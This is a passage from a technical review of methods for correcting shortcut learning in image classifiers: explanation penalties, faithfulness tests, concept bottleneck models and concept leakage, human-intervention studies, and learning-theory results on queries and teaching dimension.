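Conventional attribution methods can miss a shortcut even when it is confined to one patch of the image, as Bacha and George (2025) report in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Their method traces a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. Delzer and Bender warn that a person may also see several reassuring maps from a model that still relies on a shortcut, because many images do not contain it. They tried SpRAy, a program that clusters the maps of a whole dataset so that a person can inspect each of the model's strategies. In their demonstration, half the images of the digit zero were red, and SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognized by color from those it recognized by shape. In their harder tests, it struggled with complex features and with very rare groups of images.

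One check that takes little effort is to explain the corrected model with a method that was not used to train it. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), a paper on text classifiers, argues that if only the explanation used in training improves, the model may be "hacking" the penalty.

### Clothing on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the inference directly. They pasted small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes. The network had to name the garment, which varied in size, angle and position. Because the researchers did the pasting, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment. They then planted one of three shortcuts:

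- a colored square in the upper-left corner, like a marker on a medical image
- a background whose class went with the garment's class
- a color cast over the whole picture, like the tint of a particular scanner

In three versions of the data, the shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% and 95% of the training pictures. A fourth version had no shortcut. Each version had 20,000 training pictures and two test sets of 5,000. In one test set the shortcut matched as often as in training, and in the other it was random, so it matched 10% of the time. The researchers used ResNet18, a common convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and ViT-B/16, a transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs.

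They compared four additions to the ordinary training loss, all taken from *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a paper on answering questions about images. Two change the training pictures. Sufficiency adds a copy of each picture, with the same label, in which an average color replaces everything except the garment. Uncertainty covers the garment and trains the network to give all ten classes equal probability. The other two act on the attribution map, which they computed from input gradients. Invariance penalizes the share of the map that lies outside the garment, and Alignment rewards a map for resembling the garment's outline.

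To find out what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on pictures that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. Their measure, which they call foreground preference, is

*Φ* = *A*(foreground only) − *A*(shortcut only),

where *A* is the percentage of right answers. In the shortcut-only pictures, the shortcut always matches the class, so a network that relies on it completely can score 100%.

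In the invented hospital, the foreground-only pictures would be X-rays with any tag covered. The shortcut-only pictures would be blank images, with a tag for every ill patient and none for a healthy one. The tag model scores 50% on the first set, because it calls everyone healthy, and 100% on the second, so its *Φ* is 50 − 100 = −50. The disease model scores 90% on the first set and 50% on the second, where it can only guess, so its *Φ* is 90 − 50 = +40. If a correction leaves the tag model guessing on both sets, its *Φ* rises from −50 to 0, although it has learned nothing about lungs. *Φ* is therefore informative only alongside the two accuracies, and Dembinsky and colleagues report both.

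As intended, the uncorrected networks used the shortcuts. The more reliable the shortcut was in training, the better they did on the matching test set and the worse they did on the random one. With the colored square, ResNet18 did better on the shortcut alone than on the garment alone, even when the square had matched only half of the training pictures.

Sufficiency gave the clearest improvement. It produced the gain of up to 4.8 points in average accuracy on the random test set, and *Φ* usually rose too. The gains came mostly with the colored squares and with backgrounds that strongly matched the garment, because cutting out the garment removes both. The gains were smaller and less regular with a color cast, which cutting out the garment does not remove because the cast covers the garment too. Uncertainty rarely helped. Where it made networks worse at using the shortcut, it often made them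 worse at recognizing garments too.

By contrast, Invariance and Alignment, the two methods that act on the map, increased the share of the attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. That accuracy gain is small, especially since the researchers chose the strength of each correction by its accuracy on the random test set.

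They also explained every network with six methods. Three use gradients, as the training did, while the other three (occlusion, LIME and SHAP) hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. The maps improved most under the gradient methods and less consistently under the others. This is roughly what one would expect if the training had partly changed the explanation and not the model, but it does not prove that this happened.

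Sufficiency trains the network on garments against a plain average color, and the foreground-only test uses the same kind of picture, so some of the rise in *Φ* may come from familiarity with such pictures. The accuracy gains on the random test set are better evidence that the network changed, because that set has ordinary pictures with full backgrounds.

### Whether the new explanations were more faithful

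A more plausible map might still be worth having if it were also more faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with an average color, starting in one run with the pixels rated most important on the map and in the other with those rated least important. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. Their score adds up the differences between the two runs at each step and weights early steps more heavily, so that a difference halfway through counts about an eighth as much as one at the start.

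Neither kind of correction reliably raised this score. Invariance and Alignment raised it in some cases, mostly for ResNet18's gradient maps, but Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the garment 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on the random test set and more reliant on the garment, but all six kinds of explanation became less faithful.

The most instructive case combined all four methods on the strongest version of the colored square. Accuracy rose on the random test set and on the garment alone, accuracy fell on the square alone, and the maps moved toward the garment. Despite these signs of a successful correction, faithfulness fell under all the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the model had. The network still reacted to the square to some extent, but the new maps no longer showed it. The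 old maps had been implausible but quite faithful, because they highlighted the square that the network was using. A radiologist in this position would have a better model than before but would find it harder to tell what was still wrong with it.

A high faithfulness score means only that the map shows which parts of the picture affect the model's output when someone covers them. Those parts can include a tag, so a high score would not have shown her that the model was sound, either.

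### Evidence from chest X-rays

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021) had raised similar doubts several years earlier, in a study of medical images. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues began by assuming that networks which generalize well would have saliency maps focused on the right anatomy. They tested this on two tasks in which the shortcut reversed between training and testing. The first task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospital sources, and the shortcut was the source, which matched the diagnosis for 90% of the training images. The second was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the technician had taken the image.

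The researchers tried five corrections. Masked training shuffles all the pixels outside the relevant region to make that area unrecognizable. ActDiff gives the network both the ordinary and the shuffled image and penalizes differences between its internal responses to them. The adversarial method is also meant to reduce these differences, using a second network trained to tell the two responses apart. GradMask and RRR are gradient penalties. In the table, AUC is measured on images with the reversed shortcut. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the map's highlighted area and the mask, divided by the number in either. Gradient maps are cut down to the size of the mask for this measure.

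| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Masked training gave the highest AUC for enlarged hearts, but its maps were no better than those of the uncorrected network. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best pneumonia maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. After these results, Viviano and colleagues doubted whether such maps could be used to diagnose a network that had learned the wrong features.

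GradMask's pneumonia result is a little better than it looks. An AUC of 0.20 means that the uncorrected network usually ranked healthy patients above ill ones, because it was following a shortcut that had reversed. The rise to 0.49 suggests that the network had largely stopped following the shortcut but had not learned to recognize pneumonia, much like the tag model that ends up guessing. The pneumonia maps were also poor under every method. An overlap of 0.17 means that only about 29% of the highlighted pixels fell inside the mask, so the study provides little evidence about networks whose maps are good. The enlarged-heart masks were crude circles that cut off the edges of the image. The samples were small, and results for the same method varied considerably between training runs.

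A network trained without useful information outside the mask can still respond to what lies there. Viviano and colleagues point out that a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image. A detector learned inside the lungs can respond to a similar edge in the shoulder, and the map then highlights the shoulder whether or not that response does any harm. Shortcuts inside the mask also remain available, and a network that uses them still produces a map that looks right.

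### The case for correction

A defender of correction can accept that maps are poor evidence and still argue that corrections change models. She can add that anyone who knows about a shortcut can confirm the change without a map, by covering the tag on some X-rays, pasting it onto others, and counting how many predictions change. In Dembinsky and colleagues' data, the networks with strong, separable shortcuts passed this kind of test after training on foreground-only views. The average gain was small partly because many of the networks had little to correct. As expected, some of them lost accuracy on pictures where the shortcut still matched the label.

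Corrections have also helped on real images. Heo and colleagues used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, in which ordinary networks relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf. In the test photographs, an average color replaced this background. Accuracy on the lower-scoring class was 55% without correction, 68% with the gradient penalty and 80% with the penalty and interval training combined. On skin lesions, the penalty raised accuracy for benign lesions without colored patches from 56% to 67%, but accuracy for cancers fell from 80% to 63%. Part of that loss may have come from removing a shortcut. Only benign lesions had patches, so a model that treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer classified many cancers correctly for the wrong reason. Combining the penalty with training on small changes to the patch chosen to cause the most error gave about 70% accuracy on both groups.

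A better kind of explanation might also make it harder for a model to satisfy the penalty without changing what it relies on. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalizes the share that reaches the background, and reports that networks trained this way ignore the background even on data unlike the training set. This is encouraging for shortcuts in the background, but the method needs a mask of the foreground and does not protect against a tone that covers the lungs.

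Ying and colleagues found evidence that what people mark matters. On one set of questions about computer-generated scenes, their combined method raised accuracy under a distribution shift from 36.8% to 43.8%. When they replaced the human masks with random ones, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the benefit did not come merely from the extra penalty. They also found that an explanation's plausibility was related to accuracy when the explanation was faithful, but hardly at all when it was unfaithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answers were right about 90% of the time when the explanation was most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was least plausible.

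However, the same study complicates the advice to rely on behavioral tests. Ying and colleagues measured how well about 100 models did when they could see only the important parts of an image, and whether changes to the unimportant parts altered their answers. The best of these scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy under the distribution shift, compared with 0.86 for plain accuracy on familiar data, and adding the scores to plain accuracy did not improve the prediction. The result may not carry over to shortcuts like the tag, because the shift in the study changed which answers went with which kinds of question, not what was in the images. In the invented hospital, plain accuracy ranks the two models in the wrong order. Still, passing a test on masked images does not guarantee that a model will do well on new data in general. Testing with the particular change one is worried about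 is much safer.

Setting the strength of a correction also requires such data. When Viviano and colleagues gave the validation images the same shortcut as the training images, they could no longer tune the penalties, so they set them all to a fixed strength. On pneumonia, every method then scored below 0.5 on the reversed test set, although the uncorrected network and both gradient penalties had reached 0.92 on the validation images. They recommend drawing validation data from a different environment, which is possible even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Correcting a problem that does not exist can also make a model worse. When the direction of the image had no connection with pneumonia, masked training lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.50.

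### The limits of synthetic images

The correction was unusually easy to specify for the clothing pictures because each had a single shortcut of known strength and a garment with an exact outline. Foreground-only training depends on such an outline, but radiologists may disagree about where a diseased area ends. If the outline omits faint signs at the edge of the disease, the method trains the network to classify images without them.

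Shortcut-only pictures are even harder to make for real data. Dembinsky and colleagues could show a network the colored square by itself because they had added it themselves. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, most regions contained traces of the image's source, so nobody could separate those traces from the lung and show them to the network alone. Covering the tag would test whether the network relied on it, but would leave the other traces of the source untested.

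Viviano and colleagues' results warn against generalizing from synthetic images. Besides the X-rays, they made simple pictures in which the network had to tell one cross from two, while a small box in a corner indicated the correct answer during training and the wrong one in testing. Networks with better maps tended to be more accurate on these pictures, as the researchers had expected, but not on the X-rays.

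## Tests of models that predict through named concepts

Attribution maps don't show which property of a highlighted area matters. Teso and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a red sports car. The prediction may depend on whether the object is a car, whether it is a sports car or whether it is red, and the map looks the same in each case. TCAV tests a trained network for concepts that people have named. Another approach builds such concepts into the model, which scores each one and then computes the label from those scores alone.

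The standard version is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) adapted it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* from older work on recognizing faces and animals. One function turns an input *x* into concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a second turns the scores into a label, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). One of their two tests used knee X-rays as inputs, ten concepts including bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the severity of arthritis, from 0 to 3, as the label. The other used photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape.

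Every training image needs concept labels as well as the final label. Koh and colleagues compared these ways of training:

- Independent: *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential: *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint: both learn at once by minimizing the label loss plus *λ* times the concept loss, so *λ* sets how much a wrong concept counts.

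On the X-rays, all three versions were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the birds, an ordinary network misidentified 17.5%, the joint model 20%, and the other two versions 24%.

### Correcting one prediction

Suppose a model distinguishes two species of bird, A and B, by two concepts, black wings (*w*) and a long beak (*b*). It computes the score *s* = 3*w* + *b* − 2 and gives species A the probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). In one photograph of a bird of species A, sunlight falls on the wings, and *g* returns 0.2 for black wings and 0.8 for a long beak. The score is −0.6, the probability of A is 35%, and the model answers B. A birdwatcher can correct this without knowing the species. She sees that the wings are black and sets *w* to 1, which raises the score to 1.8 and the probability of A to 86%, so the model answers A.

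This is called a test-time intervention. It corrects one prediction but does not change *g* or *f*, so the next sunlit bird will get the same wrong score. To correct the model, someone would have to add the photograph and its concept labels to the training data and retrain *g*. An intervention alone is therefore not interactive machine learning, but it lets a person check whether *f* uses a concept as she would.

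Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of correcting concepts with a simulated user that replaced the model's scores with the true values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models on the same data. Their independent model had an error of 0.44 with its own scores and 0.16 with all ten true values. On the birds, Koh and colleagues' simulated user had to correct several groups of related concepts before the error fell much, partly because it chose them in random order. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated user never misjudged a concept.

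Interventions worked best after independent training, in which *f* learned from true concept values. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the X-rays with a *λ* of only 0.01, correcting its concepts made its predictions slightly worse.

Named concepts can also reduce a model's dependence on a shortcut without any correction. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background in training and changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing color, so each color appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor predictor of wing color.

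This protection depends on the choice of concepts. Suppose the radiologist in the invented hospital names only one concept, "fluid in the lungs", and that every ill patient and no healthy patient has it. The tag then predicts fluid as well as it predicts illness, so *g* can learn to detect the tag and report it as "fluid", with a concept accuracy of 95%. The concept still helps her, because the model now reports fluid in the 50 healthy patients with tags, and she can see that they have none.

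### Telling a model to ignore a color

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) used concepts to correct the model itself. They began with colored digits, where each digit had its own color in training but not in testing. An ordinary network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the nines' color, the attribution map highlighted the zero. A user could not correct this with a mask, because a mask over the digit covers its shape as well as its color.

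One model turns a picture into a table with a row for each object and entries for its shape, size, material, color and position. A second network predicts the class from the table, and an attribution method scores every entry. The user can then give feedback such as "never focus on the color" for one image, one class or the whole dataset. Training adds a penalty like the one for marked pixels, but applies it to table entries.

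The test used computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was gray in every training image but could be any color in the test images. The second class had a similar shortcut in the material of a sphere, and the third had none. Before correction, both kinds of model scored above 98% on validation images that contained the shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on test images without the shortcuts.

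| Model and feedback | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, masks showing the relevant objects | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Concept table, the true rule for each class | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| Concept table, "ignore gray" for every image | 81.7% | 83.3% |

The masks moved the ordinary network's maps onto the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy. The concept model's accuracy rose to 91.3%, but the simulated user had supplied the true class rules, which comes close to giving the model the answer. "Ignore gray", which is more like what a person might say after noticing the problem, raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%. Since the average over all classes rose by only 1.6 points, accuracy on the other two must have fallen, from about 96% to 83% on average. In a larger version with seven classes, masks helped at least as much as concept feedback. They raised the ordinary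 network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, while the true rules raised the concept model's from 91.0% to 95.0%.

The concept model also had an advantage because Stammer and colleagues had already used labeled objects from the original scenes to train the part that fills in the table. The entry for "gray" therefore meant gray before the user gave any feedback. That isn't guaranteed when a model learns its concepts and labels together.

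### How a concept score can carry something else

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a model gives black-winged birds of species A a score of 0.95 for "black wings" and black-winged birds of species B a score of 0.75. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect, yet *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. That difference might come from the beak or the background. Such extra information in a concept score is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves its predictions of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

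Margeloiu and colleagues exposed leakage by giving the knee X-ray models only one concept at a time. The true value of a single concept is a weak predictor of the arthritis grade, so a model that uses only the information in that concept should predict the grade poorly. The table gives the error in the predicted grade.

| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
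| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten. Joint training rewards leakage because any extra information that reaches *f* lowers the label loss.

Leakage can also occur when *g* and *f* are trained in sequence, even though *g* learns its concepts without seeing the labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained *g* to recognize the digits 4 and 5 on images that contained neither, and then trained *f* to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. Both concepts were always absent, so *f* should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary of a concept, and a 9 may look more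 like a 4 than a 1 does, so the scores still helped to separate the digits.

Leakage makes corrections unpredictable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases or alters what the model inferred about the spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason she cannot see.

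A model may also predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that attribution maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that maps for "leg color" missed the leg, even after independent training. They suspect that flaws in the maps may partly explain this. The labels may also contribute, because all birds of a species in this dataset share the same concept labels, so a model can predict leg color from any feature that identifies the species.

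### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. Parisini and colleagues measure it for each concept with a score that *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, writes as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) is how much the model's score for concept *i* reduces that uncertainty, and *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*) is how much the concept's true value reduces it. Suppose two species are equally common, and 90% of one and 10% of the other have black wings. Knowing the true wing color removes 53% of the uncertainty about the species. If the model's "black wings" score is enough to identify the species with certainty, it removes 100%, so the leakage is 0.47. Parisini and colleagues found that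 their measures strongly predicted how differently models perform under intervention.

A low leakage value does not always show that a model predicts through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one, but the energy-based model's value is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by scrambling the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on that meaning should then only be able to guess. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier type that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

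The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to *f*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on data whose concepts had no connection with the label, and accuracy fell from a high level to about 50%, as it should. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a modest number of rounded concepts can still carry unintended information, even when the concepts are meaningless, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. However, if *f* was trained only on true concept values, it could not have learned what the pattern of wrong answers reveals, and Parisini and colleagues define such models as free of leakage.

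Removing leakage ensures that *f* uses only the named answers, but *g* could still detect "fluid" from the tag instead of the lungs.

Other remedies have worked less well. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score meant to account for information the named concepts missed, but it did not consistently capture the missing concept. They also tried removing correlations between the concepts' representations, but could still predict each concept from the others.

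Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognize reptiles without the concept "scales", for example, will do badly unless it gets that information some other way. He proposes training models to predict well when a person has set all the concepts correctly, so that they can keep the extra information and still respond properly to interventions. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), correcting the concepts of jointly or sequentially trained models raised their average error on skin images, possibly because the corrections erased useful leaked information.

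This is a good argument for a model that has to be accurate and respond to corrections. It is less helpful for knowing what the model learned, because the extra information is unnamed and could include a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that this concern is legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks.

### When people make the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a bottleneck model to 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease. Each doctor diagnosed ten images and could adjust the model's 22 concepts with sliders. The model was right on 70% of the images. Seven doctors made 93 adjustments, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments mostly made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses, which suggests that the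 model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. The doctors' own accuracy was 78.6% with adjustments and 78.0% without, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

When doctors did not adjust the concept sliders, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which was more often than it was right. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the doctors trusted the model too much. But people are more likely to adjust a model they already disagree with, so leaving the sliders alone may not have caused the higher agreement.

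In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments, with 705 people. One group sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and another told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly, and was randomly assigned one of four kinds of help.

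| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts helped people on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw concepts they could not change were right about these emails 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average, and about a third of the people who could change them never did.

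On the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% of the time when they did not. But they chose when to make changes, and the more motivated participants may have made more of them. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the difference, because leaving out the people who never changed a concept raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86% but made no difference on the emails.

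People changed only 33% of the wrong concept values on the sparrows and 22% on the emails. The researchers had chosen sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, so people often left even easily checked errors uncorrected. The simulated user in Koh and colleagues' tests corrected every error it came to.

In both studies, people corrected individual predictions without changing the model. Furby and colleagues mention earlier work that came closer to correcting the model itself. In that work, people chose which concepts to remove after the relationships between concepts had shifted. Removing the concepts they chose worked better than removing random ones and only slightly less well than further training.

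### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to language models. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company says that it can trace any token the model generates to the input, to concepts a person can understand and to the training data, and that the model performs nearly as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. In a later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company says that capability and interpretability both improved as it trained models with more computing power.

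Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes correcting the model by identifying the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them while the model runs. Like the birdwatcher's intervention, this leaves the trained weights unchanged, but a developer could keep the suppression on for every later request.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its output. The company's example partly answers this, because suppressing the concepts changed what the model wrote. It does not rule out leakage, because a suppressed score may have carried information beyond the concept it was named for. Guide Labs' software documentation also lists a small "correction term" alongside the concepts, and any information in that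 term would bypass them. The company has not released the training code, so outsiders cannot retrain the model without the term and compare the results.

Leakage would be especially hard to measure in this model. Guide Labs reports in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model learned thousands of concepts it was not trained to learn, including British spelling and broken text encoding. People named these concepts after the model had learned them. Parisini and colleagues' measure compares a model's score for a concept with the concept's true value, so someone would first have to label a set of texts for each of these concepts by hand.

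## Mathematical results on what questions and explanations can establish

Labeling texts by hand to check a concept score is a version of the plainest test a person can give a model, which is to look at some of its answers and see whether they are right. Suppose the model departs from the intended concept on a fraction *e* of cases, and the person checks *n* cases drawn at random. Each one looks right with probability 1 − *e*, so the chance that all of them look right is

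(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a model is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent random checks is (1 − p)^n. For a model that is wrong on 1% of cases, this chance is about 37% after 100 checks and 5% after 300. The formula holds for any model, however complicated, and the person checking does not need to understand how it works.

Interactive training requires more checking because the person tests a series of models, and each one could pass by luck. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) deals with this by increasing the number of checks from one model to the next. For example, to keep the total risk of a lucky pass at 5%, the method can allow half of that risk for the first model, a quarter for the second, and so on. The first model then has to get about 370 answers right in a row, and the tenth about 990. The cases must also be new each time, since the model has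 trained on the old ones.

The formula assumes that the person notices every mistake. If she overlooks one in five, a model that is wrong on 1% of cases has a 9% chance of passing 300 checks, instead of 5%.

A worse problem is that *e* applies only to the pool of cases the radiologist draws from. If every ill patient at the invented hospital has a tag and no healthy patient does, *e* is zero for the tag model, and it will pass all her checks, however many she makes. At a hospital without tags, where the model is wrong half the time, seven random checks would almost always catch an error, but she cannot check cases from a hospital whose images she doesn't have.

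### Asking for counterexamples

Most random checks fall on cases where all the plausible models agree. Angluin mainly studies learners that ask better questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one case belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts the rule or supplies a counterexample. In Angluin's poker example, a learner trying to work out when one hand beats another might propose that a hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher could answer with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. A round of Crayons is roughly an equivalence query in which the designer's next strokes are the counterexample.

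A learner can identify the right rule from a few counterexamples. Suppose the right rule is one of a million candidates. The learner proposes a rule that gives, in each case, the answer that most of the remaining candidates give. Any counterexample is a case where the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, and 20 counterexamples are enough to leave only one.

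This works only if the learner may propose rules that are not candidates. Suppose each candidate accepts exactly one string of 20 zeros and ones. A learner that may propose only candidates might eliminate just one per query and need up to 1,048,575 queries. If it may also propose the rule that accepts no strings, the only possible counterexample is the string that the correct rule accepts, so one query is enough.

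Real users fail to meet the assumption that the teacher accepts a rule only if it is right everywhere. Angluin doubts that a human expert can be expected to do this and suggests random checks as a practical substitute, which brings back the problem of the pool. If a designer accepts a hand tracker after looking at three pictures, the program continues as if she had answered an equivalence query, although she has not established that the tracker is right everywhere.

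Even a membership query can be difficult. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumors, where a program may be unable to produce a realistic image with the feature needed for the query. It may then be more reasonable to ask about whole groups of cases in a higher-level language. Provided it has a word for tags, the program could ask whether everyone with a tag is ill, and the radiologist could answer no and name a healthy patient who has one.

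### The fewest examples that settle a concept

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, let the teacher choose the examples. Let *C* be the class of all concepts that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a concept *c* is a list of labeled examples that fits *c* and nothing else in *C*. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

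td(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for *c*).

The teacher has to know the target concept and the concept class, but she does not have to know the learner's algorithm, because the examples must work for every learner that never contradicts them.

A threshold on a line has a teaching dimension of two, because the closest example on each side is enough to rule out every other threshold. Suppose the line orders 100 patients by how cloudy their lungs look, and the intended threshold falls between the 40th and the 41st. The teacher labels the 40th healthy and the 41st ill. These two patients can also serve as a test, because any model that applies a threshold to cloudiness and labels both correctly must divide all the patients as intended.

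The test is so short because somebody already knows that the model uses a cut-off on cloudiness. A model that uses the tag instead would also pass if the 40th patient has no tag and the 41st has one. The teacher can prevent this by picking two patients near the cut-off who both have tags, since a rule based only on tags treats them alike. If the cut-off might differ between patients with and without tags, she needs two examples from each group. With ten yes-or-no features and a possibly different cut-off for every combination, she needs 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 examples, and she must have thought of all ten features. A large neural network can represent far more complicated exceptions than these.

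Goldman and Kearns describe a simple class of concepts that has the largest possible teaching dimension. One concept accepts every case, and each of the others accepts every case but one. A teacher can show that there is an exception with one example, the exception itself, but must present every case to show that there is none, because any case left out could be the exception. Confirming that no fault remains can therefore take far more examples than detecting one, even when the concepts are trivial. If the learner already knew that there was an exception, one example would always be enough.

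Knowing the learner's algorithm can also make teaching easier. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends the theory to learners that pick one model by optimization. A support vector machine on a line puts its threshold halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, so the teacher can use any two examples at equal distances from the target threshold, one on each side. Zhu and colleagues show that two examples also suffice with any number of features, if the target boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. The teacher must already know the exact boundary to place such a pair, so someone who is still deciding whether botanical gardens count as gardening cannot do it.

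People do not teach this way even when the boundary is in front of them. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, had 31 people arrange pictures of objects by how easily one can grasp them with one hand, label each as graspable or not, and teach the labels to a robot with as few pictures as they thought necessary. None of them started at the boundary. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable, and the average lesson took about eight examples. (The robot was not learning anything, so the study shows how people teach and not how well it works.)

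Khan and colleagues argue that this may be sensible if the robot could be attending to something irrelevant, such as color. Two objects of nearly equal graspability still differ in color and other ways, so most of the rules that separate them use the wrong feature. In their model, the learner picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit the examples. Suppose there are three irrelevant features, and the two examples differ on each by a third of its range. The learner is then wrong half the time if the examples are at the boundary, and 37.5% of the time if they are extreme.

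### What a constraint on explanations is worth

A person can also narrow down the candidates by stating what the model should base its answers on. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) calculate how many labels such a statement can save.

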